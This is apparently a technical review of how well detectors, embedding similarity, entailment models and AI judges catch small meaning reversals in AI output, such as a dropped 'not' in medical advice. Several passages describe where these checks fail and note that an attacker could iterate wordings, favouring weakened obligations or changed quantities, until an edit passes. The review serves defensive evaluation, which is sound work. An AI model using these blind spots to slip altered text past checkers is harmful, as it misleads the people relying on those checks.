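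In the extension scenario, one volunteer who judged the answers from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, and another who could look things up scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, these estimates are imprecise, but they fit Schuster and colleagues' explanation that the classifier failed because style depends on who or what produced the words, not on whether the content is true. Stylometry had some success in detecting human deception because people often write differently when they lie. But a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style, and a program that deletes a "not" from a news article leaves only words the journalist wrote.

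### Newer detectors of AI editing

Grover and GPT-2 are seven years old, and detectors have improved a lot since. Recent ones can recognise text that an AI has edited rather than written, and some can identify the words it changed, but they still don't solve the problem of reversals.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares human texts with 273,420 versions that three language models edited. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using 14 measures of style, such as vocabulary range and sentence length, reached 0.97 at separating human texts from fully AI-written ones, but only 0.80 at separating human texts from AI-edited ones. EditLens, a neural detector built for edited text, reached 0.97 on the edited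 texts and caught 91% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Those results are good, but they are for heavy editing. The models had instructions to change 30, 50 or 70% of each text, and the classes became easier to separate as the share of changed text grew. A one-word reversal changes a far smaller share of the text.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing to a tool for finding a single altered word. For each word in a text, the detector estimates the probability q that an AI edited it and the size μ of the change, then multiplies the two. To train it, the researchers aligned human texts with AI-edited versions to label each word as kept, substituted or inserted. Once trained, the detector needs only the suspect text. It identified edited words with an AUC of 0.885.

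Four features of the design make it a poor detector of reversals:

- A deleted word has no position in the edited text, so Bao and colleagues could not give it a label. Nothing in the training teaches the detector to notice a missing "not".
- For a substituted word, μ depends on how far its meaning in context lies from that of the original, as measured by an embedding model. A swap such as "withhold" for "administer" could count as a small change, as it did for Frias's similarity guard.
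- Light corrections by an AI, such as an instruction to fix any mistakes, barely move the score for the whole text.
- Edits by people don't raise it. The average score was 0.01087 for students' first drafts and 0.01089 for their own revisions, compared with 0.594 for AI-edited versions.

Bao and colleagues also tried the reverse case, in which people edit AI-written text. This is much closer to an injected edit. When professional writers revised AI-written passages, the overall score fell in 96.8% of cases. It fell by an average of 0.309 inside the regions they edited and 0.106 elsewhere. However, a checker can detect a fall only by also scoring the earlier version, and anyone who has that version can compare the two texts directly. The score also fell more when the writers changed more, so changing a single word would probably lower it very little.

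Newer detectors therefore identify who or what wrote the words, as Grover could in 2019, but in finer detail. They don't show whether a flagged word is a better synonym or reverses an instruction, and neither of these two studies tested one-word reversals. A watermark may help locate an edit, but only for someone who holds its key.

### Statements that no longer fit together

A contradiction within a text can also reveal that it was altered. In the imaginary version of Bentley's statement, "I did know he was going to use the gun" contradicts a later sentence in which he denies knowing that Craig had a gun "until he shot". A reader can notice this without knowing how Bentley or the police wrote.

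Coulthard used smaller misfits of this kind in the case of Carl Bridgewater, a newspaper boy whose murder led to the conviction of four men in 1979. He argued that the police had invented questions to turn a confession by one of the men, Patrick Molloy, into an interview record. In that record, an officer asks whether Molloy saw the boy's body, and Molloy replies that "he was on the settee", where "it" would be more natural. No court tested the argument, because the prosecution conceded the appeal after other evidence of forgery emerged.

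With factual edits, the misfit usually comes from a sentence that the editor forgot to update. Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, measured how often AI editors leave such sentences behind. He generated artificial research papers from a list of facts, so that he knew which sentences depended on which fact, and then asked models to change one fact and revise the paper accordingly. In one paper, the number of documents in a dataset drops from 215 to 80. Sentences that depend on a fact like this come in four types:

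| How the sentence depends on the fact | Example | Share of dependent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 65% |
| Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 12% |
| Rewords the label | "of intermediate scope" | 9% |
| Describes it freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 14% |

The models corrected nearly all the repeated numbers and standard labels. Five models corrected between 14.8% and 70.5% of the reworded and free descriptions. The best, a Claude Opus model, dropped to 55.5% when it had to write a plan before editing.

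Every sentence that the editor misses is a possible clue that the text was altered. Someone who alters only one word leaves nearly all of these clues in place. In Kruthof's tests, a simple program that changed only the sentences directly targeted by the edit corrected just 4.1% of the dependent sentences. An AI editor that revises the whole paper removes most of the obvious clues and leaves mainly the vague ones. A reader will notice at once if a paper gives two different sizes for its dataset, but is much more likely to miss that "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer fits after an edit cuts the dataset to 80 documents.

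Kruthof tested editors, so his figures don't show how often a checker would notice the traces an edit leaves in other sentences. The edits changed facts, such as the size of a dataset, and he deliberately excluded edits that weaken a claim. The benchmark is evidence that small edits can leave such traces, but it doesn't measure how often reversals would be detected.

Kruthof also used a language model to check whether real papers contain such dependent claims. The model searched 199 papers from April 2026 that presented benchmarks or datasets for language technology, looking for paragraphs in which a number supports a description such as "large-scale" or "near-perfect". It found at least one in 74 papers, or 37.2% (95% confidence interval 30.8 to 44.1%). One paragraph was enough for a paper to count, so even in those 74 papers most facts may have had no such description.

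### When there is no contradiction to find

Chatbot replies are much shorter than research papers, and many state a dose or an instruction only once, so no other sentence contradicts an altered version. General remarks don't reveal the change either, because a sentence like "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure" fits advice to take ibuprofen or to avoid it.

Errors a model makes while writing may leave fewer contradictions than edits inserted afterward. Each sentence a model writes is based partly on the ones before it, so if it misreads a failed trial as successful in the first line of a summary, it may well go on to recommend the treatment, making the whole summary wrong but consistent.

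Even a plain contradiction doesn't show which sentence was altered. A reader of the doctored Bentley statement would find both that Bentley knew about the gun and that he didn't, and would need other evidence to choose between them. Some apparent contradictions also don't come from a change of meaning. The judge in 1952 thought that "the gun" contradicted Bentley's claim that he hadn't known Craig was armed. If Coulthard is right, Bentley was answering a policeman's question, and there was no conflict.

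## How well do automatic comparisons with a source or original catch reversals?

Unlike an internal contradiction, a reference text can show which statement changed. Word-by-word comparison is not enough when the wording also differs for harmless reasons, so programs then either score how similar the two texts are or test whether one follows from the other.

### Similarity scores

Word overlap puts the reversed ibuprofen sentence (0.89) far ahead of the faithful paraphrase (0.13) because it counts shared words and nothing else. Embedding models ought to do better, since they can learn from large amounts of text that "avoid" and "not take" mean much the same. Such a model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that defines a direction in space. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

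cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

A made-up example with three numbers per vector shows how a sentence and its negation can have similar vectors. Suppose the first two numbers describe topic and wording, and the third is positive for a warning and negative for a recommendation. The original warning is (3, 4, 1) and the reversed version is (3, 4, −1). Their dot product is 24 and both have a length of √26, so their cosine is 24/26, or 0.92. A paraphrase that keeps the warning but changes the wording might be (5, 0, 1), whose cosine with the original is 16/26, or 0.62. The reversed version scores higher because it differs only in the sign of the third number, which is small next to the other two. Real vectors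 have no single number reserved for negation, and how much negation affects them depends on the model's training.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that widely used embedding models can rate a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. In one test, nine models compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth gave both 0.95. On a larger collection, the result depended on how close the paraphrase was. When people had rated the paraphrase as almost identical in meaning to the original, the models on average placed it closer than the negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated it as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in 52%.

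Long sentences dilute a negation further. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for which funding "may be available". Negating the sentence left its vector's cosine similarity to the original at 0.98, whereas a harmless change of emphasis, to "may very well be available", lowered it to 0.96.

Part of the weakness comes from how the test pairs are worded rather than from the models. Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on two tasks, first with pairs like those people naturally write. In these pairs, reversals keep most of the original's words and faithful rewrites replace them. The AUC was exactly zero in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning every reversal scored closer to its original than every faithful rewrite did. When word overlap was held equal, the two best set-ups separated reversals from faithful rewrites with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90.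 The set-up in the working product that failed to flag any of 56 harmful rewrites stayed close to 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

So some embeddings do register a reversal, but a fixed cutoff can't reliably detect it. The best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap, and the cosine alone doesn't indicate which kind a pair is. Developers use fixed cutoffs anyway. Frias tested the ready-made checks in LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building AI applications. LlamaIndex's check accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with the right answer is at least 0.8, and it accepted 42.5 to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding. LangChain's filter deletes a document as redundant if its cosine with another is above 0.95, and in 20 to 90% of cases it deleted the document that disagreed. The developers' own tests for these components contained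 no pairs of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings.

### Can a better score fix this?

Distance between sentences is a poor measure of contradiction, because two sentences that contradict a third can agree with each other. For example, "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and "The town's population in 2010 was 1,200" both contradict "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010." A program that searches for contradictions by closeness would need the third sentence to be close to the first two. The first two would then also be close to each other, so the program would wrongly report that they contradict each other.

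In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) tested cosine similarity on 1,966 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, then compared the paraphrase with both versions. The contradicting version scored higher than the agreeing one for only 1.2% of the paraphrases, so someone with a paraphrase and two candidate originals could use cosine similarity to pick the right one. But a checker with one original and one suspect text has only a single score, and contradicting versions also score very high.

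The conditions were also favourable. Banerjee and Usbeck threw out any paraphrase that had lost a number or a capitalised word, and 61% of the edits changed a number, 21% changed a name, and only 1% added or removed a negation.

Their own model replaces closeness with a measure of clash. It describes each text by n slots. For slot i, a text has a commitment aᵢ between 0 and 1, which is high if the text fills that slot, and a value vᵢ. The clash between a query q and a stored text d is

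K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ(q) aᵢ(d) ‖vᵢ(q) − vᵢ(d)‖².

Two texts clash if they fill the same slot with different values. The two sentences about 1,200 residents can therefore have a clash score of zero with each other and a high score with the sentence about 1,400. On the Wikipedia pairs, the clash score ranked contradictions above agreeing sentences three times as often as SparseCL, the previous method. But the learned values turned out to identify the numbers in a sentence, so there is little reason to expect the model to find a missing "not".

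Others have tried to repair ordinary embeddings. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining embedding models on contrasting examples written by a language model. Both are sensible, but Frias's results suggest that such repairs should also be tested on texts written separately from the developers' own examples. Frias used one collection to tune a gate that combined cosine with word overlap. The gate reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on another of the project's own collections, but only 0.533 on texts written in a separate session. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of unaltered texts that pass, so guessing gives 0.5 and the second result is close to chance.

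### Entailment checking, step by step

An entailment check tests the relation that matters. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and returns one of three verdicts: the first entails the second, the first contradicts it, or neither (called "neutral"). A full check of a longer text works like this:

1. The program splits the suspect text into separate claims. "Take the tablets with food and avoid ibuprofen" becomes two claims.
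2. For each claim, it searches the reference text for the passage most likely to confirm or refute it.
3. It tests whether the passage entails the claim. If the reference is the original output, it also tests whether the suspect text entails each claim in the original.
4. It flags contradictions as possible reversals and neutral verdicts as additions or omissions for someone to look at.

For the ibuprofen warning, "The patient should not take ibuprofen with this medicine", a perfect NLI model would give these verdicts:

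| Suspect text | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen must be avoided while on this drug. | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The patient should take ibuprofen with this medicine. | No, contradiction | No, contradiction | Flag a reversal |
| The patient should not take ibuprofen or paracetamol with this medicine. | No, neutral | Yes | Flag an addition |
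| (The sentence is missing.) | Nothing to test | No, neutral | Flag an omission |

Unlike word overlap and cosine similarity, the check passes the paraphrase and flags the reversal. Catching the missing sentence requires testing both directions. If someone deletes the whole warning, every remaining sentence still follows from the original, so only the reverse test, whether the original follows from the edited version, reveals the loss. The reverse test is much less useful against a source document, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source and a program can't easily tell a dangerous omission from ordinary shortening.

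In the first row, "must be avoided" is stronger than "should not take", so a strict model could label the harmless paraphrase neutral. A lenient model would accept it, but might also accept a contract in which someone had weakened "must" to "should".

### Where entailment checks break

Small NLI models don't reliably return the verdicts in the table. When Frias replaced the similarity guard with a small NLI model, the model's AUC was 0.831 on one of the project's own collections but 0.533 on the separately written one. The second collection had only 40 texts, so the confidence interval is wide (0.36 to 0.71), but even 0.71 would be poor for a safety check.

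Small language models also have particular trouble with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* compares how well four of them detected hallucinations before and after the text was negated. On one of its three collections, without worked examples in the prompt, the F1 score of Qwen3-4B fell from 82.8 to 28.2 and that of Mistral-7B from 80.9 to 36.8. On another, the losses were mostly smaller and one model barely changed. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) covers open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They were right on 89 to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 53 to 64% of negated ones. The models in these papers are small or untuned, and an NLI component in a checking program that uses little compute is likely to be of similar size.

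Larger models are much better at the three-way test. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares an NLI model with three open language models on scientific claims. When the two kinds of model disagreed, the NLI model was right only 12 to 14% of the time, compared with 76 to 78% for the language model. Usually the NLI model had labelled the claim as supported or contradicted, while the language model had labelled the evidence as insufficient.

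The language models differed most in how often they labeled a contradicted claim as supported, the error that matters for reversals. Mistral did this 57 times, Llama 3.1 32 times and Qwen3 only twice. A cautious combination of Qwen3 and the NLI model made the results worse overall, because it corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overruled 133 correct ones.

#### Long sources

With a long source, the program may compare a claim with the wrong passage. In Kwok and colleagues' medical test, this was worse than having no passage. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested wrong passages that were on the right topic. Legal writers cite a specific page of a court ruling to support a statement. Verma changed some citations to a different case and others to a different page of the same case, then gave 14 model configurations each statement and its cited text.

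The models flagged 93 to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they flagged 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the same subject. A program checking a claim about combining ibuprofen with another drug could make the same mistake if it retrieves a paragraph on ibuprofen's side effects.

| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged |
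|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

On court opinions, newer models raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, but none caught more wrong pages. Prompting the models to verify that the cited page supported the statement raised the hit rate by 10 to 28 points, but also raised the false-alarm rate. This test is in one respect harder than finding a reversal, because the wrong page usually fails to support the statement without contradicting it, which leaves the model no definite conflict to find.

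#### Implied meaning and combined facts

Some claims follow from a source only with outside knowledge. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a football example in which the source mentions "United" and the claim mentions the "Red Devils". A model that links this nickname to Manchester United will label the claim as supported, while a person who doesn't know the nickname may disagree. Of the paper's 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 9.1% were ambiguous for this or another reason, and a further 6.7% had the wrong label.

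Other claims can be checked only by combining several statements. Suppose a leaflet says on page one that the medicine is an anticoagulant and on page four that patients on anticoagulants must not take anti-inflammatory painkillers. Neither page mentions ibuprofen. To refute "The patient should take ibuprofen with this medicine", a program has to find both pages and combine them with the fact that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. A program that tests one passage at a time will label each one neutral and miss the contradiction.

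Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck 7B, a small model trained specifically to check facts, fell well behind OpenAI's o1 on two datasets that require several steps of reasoning. Training it on artificial multi-step examples improved it substantially without harming its results elsewhere.

The splitting step can also introduce reversals. If a program splits "Take ibuprofen only if your doctor agrees" into the claims "Take ibuprofen" and "Your doctor agrees", it has removed the condition before any comparison begins.

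### How researchers build tests from small edits

To measure how well a checker finds a small change, researchers need texts that differ in that change and as little else as possible. Gardner and colleagues created such texts, called contrast sets, by having experts edit existing test items by hand. A model gets full credit for a set only if it answers every version correctly, so it can't succeed by relying on the topic or a telltale word that all versions share.

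Ma and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in BUMP. For 693 of the 889 pairs, they told annotators which type of error to insert, to ensure enough examples of each type. For the other 196, the annotators could insert any single error. Since both summaries in a pair have nearly the same length, style and content, a difference in score must come from the error. Older collections of model-written summaries didn't allow that conclusion, because their summaries could differ in length and contain several errors each.

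Ma and colleagues measured two abilities that turned out to be quite different. The first was how often a metric scored the faithful summary above its altered twin. The second was the AUC when the metric had to separate faithful from altered summaries of many different articles. For the 693 pairs with assigned error types, the results included:

| Metric | What it measures | Faithful twin scored higher | AUC |
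|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | How probable a language model finds the summary | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| DAE | Entailment between grammatical relations | 87.9% | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | Whether article and summary give the same answers to questions | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| SummaC | Entailment between sentences | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared word pairs | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 66.1% | 0.51 |

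BARTScore detected the change in nine out of ten pairs, but its scores vary so much between articles that a low score is weak evidence that a summary is wrong. The AUC matters more in practice than this pairwise result, because a checker who has both versions of a summary can compare the words directly without a metric, and one who has only the suspect version can't make a pairwise comparison.

Errors that reused words from the article were generally harder to detect than errors that introduced new words. Many reversals reuse the source's words. For instance, swapping the insurer and the driver adds no new words.

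#### SummEdits

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) describe a cheaper way to build such tests. An annotator first confirms that a summary is faithful to its document. A language model then makes many slightly edited versions of the summary, and the same annotator labels each one as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The annotator has already read the document, so each label takes little time. After dropping the borderline cases, the researchers had 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including news, legal bills, Shakespeare scenes and sales calls, at a cost of about $300 per domain.

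One edit changed a method for use when training data is "limited" into a method for when it is "abundant". Other edits changed only the style. These harmless edits are an important control, because a program that flags every change would raise a false alarm on each of them.

GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people and 65.7% for QAFactEval, the best specialised program. GPT-4 did best on inserted negations (92.7%) and worst on antonyms (81.3%), so a large model that reads both texts didn't have the problem with negation that embeddings have. It scored 94.3% on summaries with four types of error but 81.0% on those with only one, which puts a lone reversal among the harder cases.

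In another condition, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original summary as well as the document, and its score rose to 88.9%, close to the human level. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in matching the summary to a long document, not in seeing that two short sentences disagree. This is a strong reason for anyone who deploys a checker to store the original output.

The same paper also shows that a high score on an easy test doesn't guarantee a high score on a harder one. SummaC, the sentence-level entailment program, scored 96.8% on 150 summaries that a simple program had altered, and caught every negated sentence, but it scored 58.8% on SummEdits.

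#### SummExecEdit

Summaries in SummEdits often contain several changes. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made the benchmark harder in *SummExecEdit* by having a model pick one passage of a summary and write a replacement, which a program then inserted (an "executable edit"). The model also had to explain each error it planted, which provided reference explanations for all 2,121 altered summaries. The researchers added 2,120 faithful summaries from SummEdits.

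The researchers scored detection and explanation separately, because a model can flag a summary for the wrong reason. Claude 3 Opus caught 67% of the altered summaries, and its explanations scored 0.73 out of 1. Its joint score, which gives credit only for a correct explanation of a detected error, was 0.49, the highest of more than 20 models. In a sample of faulty explanations, 45.4% pointed to an unrelated part of the text. A reviewer who is given the wrong location may conclude that the summary was flagged by mistake.

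Hit rates alone would have been misleading in this test. Llama 3.1 8B caught 87% of the altered summaries, more than any other model, but classified only 53.7% of all the summaries correctly. Since half the summaries were faithful, it must have wrongly flagged about 80% of the faithful ones.

Thorat and colleagues removed all edits that changed a date, a number or an antonym because they considered these trivial to detect. Although this makes the benchmark a better test of subtle reading, it tests reversals less well because many of them are antonym swaps. *C2-Faith* (2026), a study of errors planted in written reasoning, has a result consistent with their view. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93 to 95% of swapped numbers and operators but only 81% of moderately rewritten steps, so a small edit can be easier for a careful model to catch than a larger one.

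#### Shortcuts in the test data

Model-written edits can also have a recognisable style. Banerjee and Usbeck examined two older contradiction benchmarks for which GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases. A single feature of each passage, measured without the text it was supposed to contradict, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.99 on the other. The contradictions contained more denials and placeholder names. A checker could score well by recognising this style, without comparing the two texts. In the Wikipedia benchmark, each sentence is the correct answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a checker can't gain by preferring certain sentences.

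Automated checks can prevent some of these problems. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) describes a method for making a document support the opposite of one claim. A model rewrites only the passage that supports the claim, and a program checks how long the edit is and whether the old passage is gone. A separate AI judge checks that the document now supports the opposite claim and that the surrounding text is intact. The resulting change comes close to an injected edit, although the rewritten passage may be longer than one word.

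### What 2026 models reach

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, but few researchers have rerun the same tests. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a sample of 146 SummEdits summaries of chats and meetings. Without a checklist, the model passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 82.9% on the chat summaries and 80.4% on the meeting summaries, and people scored about 90% on both.

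Three years of progress seem to have made surprisingly little difference here, but the sample is small. With 73 inconsistent summaries, the margin of error on the hit rate is about ten points either way, so the true balanced accuracy could be several points higher. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect disputed labels, as in the benchmarks that Seo and colleagues cleaned up. When they corrected those labels and removed ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models, so small differences between scores are not very reliable.

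The instructions also mattered. When Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet apply a ten-item checklist and reject any summary that failed even one item, it caught 83.6% of the inconsistent summaries but passed only 76.7% of the consistent ones.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested a setup closer to an AI assistant that answers from documents. They planted one false claim in the source passages, had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from the altered passages, and then had the same three models check the answers against the original passages. One alteration changed a jury's verdict for the defence in a trial over the drug Zantac to a verdict for the plaintiff, and another changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%.

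When an answer had adopted the false claim, the models flagged it in 84.6% of checks. The rate dropped to 66.7% when an answer stated both the true and the false version. The models raised no false alarms in 42 checks of the few answers that gave the original claim despite the altered passages. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 other alarms that had looked false and found no genuine false alarms. Most of those answers contained some other error, and the rest were unclear or had the wrong label.

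The Zantac case is a full reversal, but few of the planted claims were negations, and the 84.6% covers all types of change together. The models were also given short source passages that the researchers had already selected, so they did not have to do the search that caused so much trouble in Verma's test. Even so, they missed about one planted error in seven.

### Tests in translation

A translation can't be compared with its source word by word, because the two share hardly any words. A checker must either use a model that works across languages or translate the output back and compare the result with the source. Back-translation is easy to read but ambiguous, because if a "not" is missing, either translation step may have dropped it.

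A simple mechanical check can help catch some edits. Banerjee and Usbeck's rule that every number and capitalised word must be preserved would catch a dose that changed from 5 to 50. No equally simple rule exists for negation. A program could count the negative words in both texts, but "avoid", "unless" and "fail to" can all express negation without "not", and a good translator often replaces one with another.

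In 2021, the machine-translation conference WMT ran a shared task on critical errors that asked systems to find dangerous mistranslations using only the source and the translation. The error categories included changes of negation or sentiment, as well as wrong numbers, wrong names, toxic language and risks to health or safety. A single score on such a task therefore combines reversals with errors that a program can detect in different ways.

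Current AI judges still miss many mistranslations. In Metzger and colleagues' study, the judges missed a third of the major errors in a Pali test set, though they may do better in languages with more training data.

### From a benchmark score to a reversal in use

About half the summaries in Asgari and colleagues' sample were wrong. In ordinary use, perhaps one output in a thousand contains a reversal, roughly the rate of negation errors among the three better translators in Metzger and colleagues' study. If a company checked 100,000 outputs at that rate, using a checker with Sonnet's hit and false-alarm rates from Asgari and colleagues' sample, it would catch 76 of the 100 reversals and flag about 8,900 harmless outputs. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would concern a reversal. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.9% to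 below 0.08%. A benchmark with a few hundred faithful texts is too small to show whether a checker meets that standard.

Accuracy alone hides this problem. One of Asgari and colleagues' checklists for security reports caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed, and 52% on a balanced one. Estimating how a checker will behave when reversals are rare requires knowing both the share of flawed reports it catches and the share of correct reports it passes.

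An attacker who has access to the checker can try one wording after another until something passes, whereas benchmark edits are fixed in advance. Against an attacker, the average hit rate matters less than whether any harmful edit gets through. Thorat and colleagues found 60 altered summaries that all of their models accepted, many of them with subtle shifts in meaning. Frias's guard was even worse at ranking weakened obligations and changed quantities than negations, which suggests that an attacker would try those edits first.

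It isn't clear whether planted edits make a test too easy or too hard to represent errors that a model makes unprompted. BUMP suggests that they make it too hard. The metrics it tested had AUCs of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 on the human-made errors, while most scored 0.70 to 0.84 on a comparable set of errors by older summarising models.

*PrefixNLI* (2025), a study of small entailment models that check a text while another model is still writing it, reports contrary evidence. MiniCheck's F1 score for unfaithful text was 72.9 on material from SummEdits but 33.3 on RAGTruth material, a collection of errors that language models made on their own. F1 falls when errors are rare, which may explain part of that gap. A company has to test its checker on reversals collected from its own model to know how often the checker will catch them.

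## Do AI judges change their verdict when an answer is reversed?

Developers who have no reference text, or no time to compare against one, often ask a language model to judge whether an answer is good enough. This AI judge usually receives the question, the answer and a rubric of one or more written criteria, and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. Reversing an answer's meaning should change the verdict, but in published tests it often doesn't. Depending on the judge and the test, about 9% to 88% of altered answers changed the verdict.

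### Two demands on a judge

Suppose the criterion is "The answer warns against taking ibuprofen with this medicine". A judge should pass both the original warning and a faithful paraphrase, and it should fail the version without "not". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure these two demands separately. If J(x) is the verdict on a text x and T is an edit, then

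S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged,

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits that change the correct verdict.

A perfect judge scores 1 on both S and R. A judge that passes everything (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes its verdict after any edit (S = 0, R = 1) both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of S and R is possible. A judge whose verdict never changes when someone rewords or reformats an answer may therefore still miss every reversal. Most earlier research on judges measured only this steadiness, for example by checking whether longer answers get better marks.

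### How training for steadiness can backfire

Researchers first studied this problem in image recognition. A common defence against adversarial examples, such as images with barely noticeable noise added, is to train the model to give the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of a training image.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks also have the opposite fault. They could alter the part of almost any image that determines its class without changing the network's internal activity. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that models with the defence missed more changes of class than models without it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial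 Perturbations*, tested models with a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size wouldn't alter their answers. They made changes below that size that altered what people saw in the image, so the models' unchanged answers were wrong.

The same thing could happen with text, for example if developers trained a judge to keep its verdict whenever two answers differ by at most three words. The judge would learn to ignore typos and harmless synonyms, but also a deleted "not". No other limit would work either, for the same reason that word overlap fails.

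The conflict comes from using the size of an edit to decide whether it is harmless. If people check which training edits preserve the meaning, a judge can in principle learn to meet both demands. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) takes roughly this approach with language models, training them on examples of both faults, which it calls "fickleness" and "obstinacy". Researchers have used antonym swaps and added negations, among other edits, to expose obstinacy.

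### Small edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues ran the closest published test to a one-word reversal. They asked AI judges to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A language model made small edits to the claims, and three people labelled each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept 246 edits that most labellers agreed strengthened the claim, and 96 that changed only its format, tone or clause order.

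Each of seven judges scored every claim. The researchers set each judge's pass mark so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning.

| Edit | Share that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
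| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general rule | 35.8% |
| Claim extended to a wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the meaning changes, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%. The size of the edit doesn't explain the misses. Edits that strengthened a quantifier typically changed a sentence's length by only 3.2%, yet they were among those the judges detected most often.

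None of these edits turns a claim into its opposite, so judges may do better on a dropped "not". The low rate for hedges is more worrying for weakened obligations, because changing "must" to "should" also alters how strongly a sentence commits to something without changing what it is about.

### Opposite answers and opposite criteria

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested complete opposites, but with a much weaker judge. They took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical questions with criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. The model Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged each answer separately. The 493 valid pairs came out as follows:

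| Answer written to satisfy | Answer written to violate | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 | 37.7% |
| Fail | Pass | 88 | 17.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Fail | Fail | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the top row is correct. Random guessing would produce that result in 25% of pairs. The judge correctly flagged 60.4% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 40.6% of the satisfying ones.

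These figures are weak evidence about stronger judges. Qwen2.5-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the researchers ran it at a setting that makes its verdicts partly random. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but Mistral-7B is also a small model and may not always have written what they asked for. Mistral also wrote each answer in full, so the two in a pair could differ in length, style and content as well as on the criterion.

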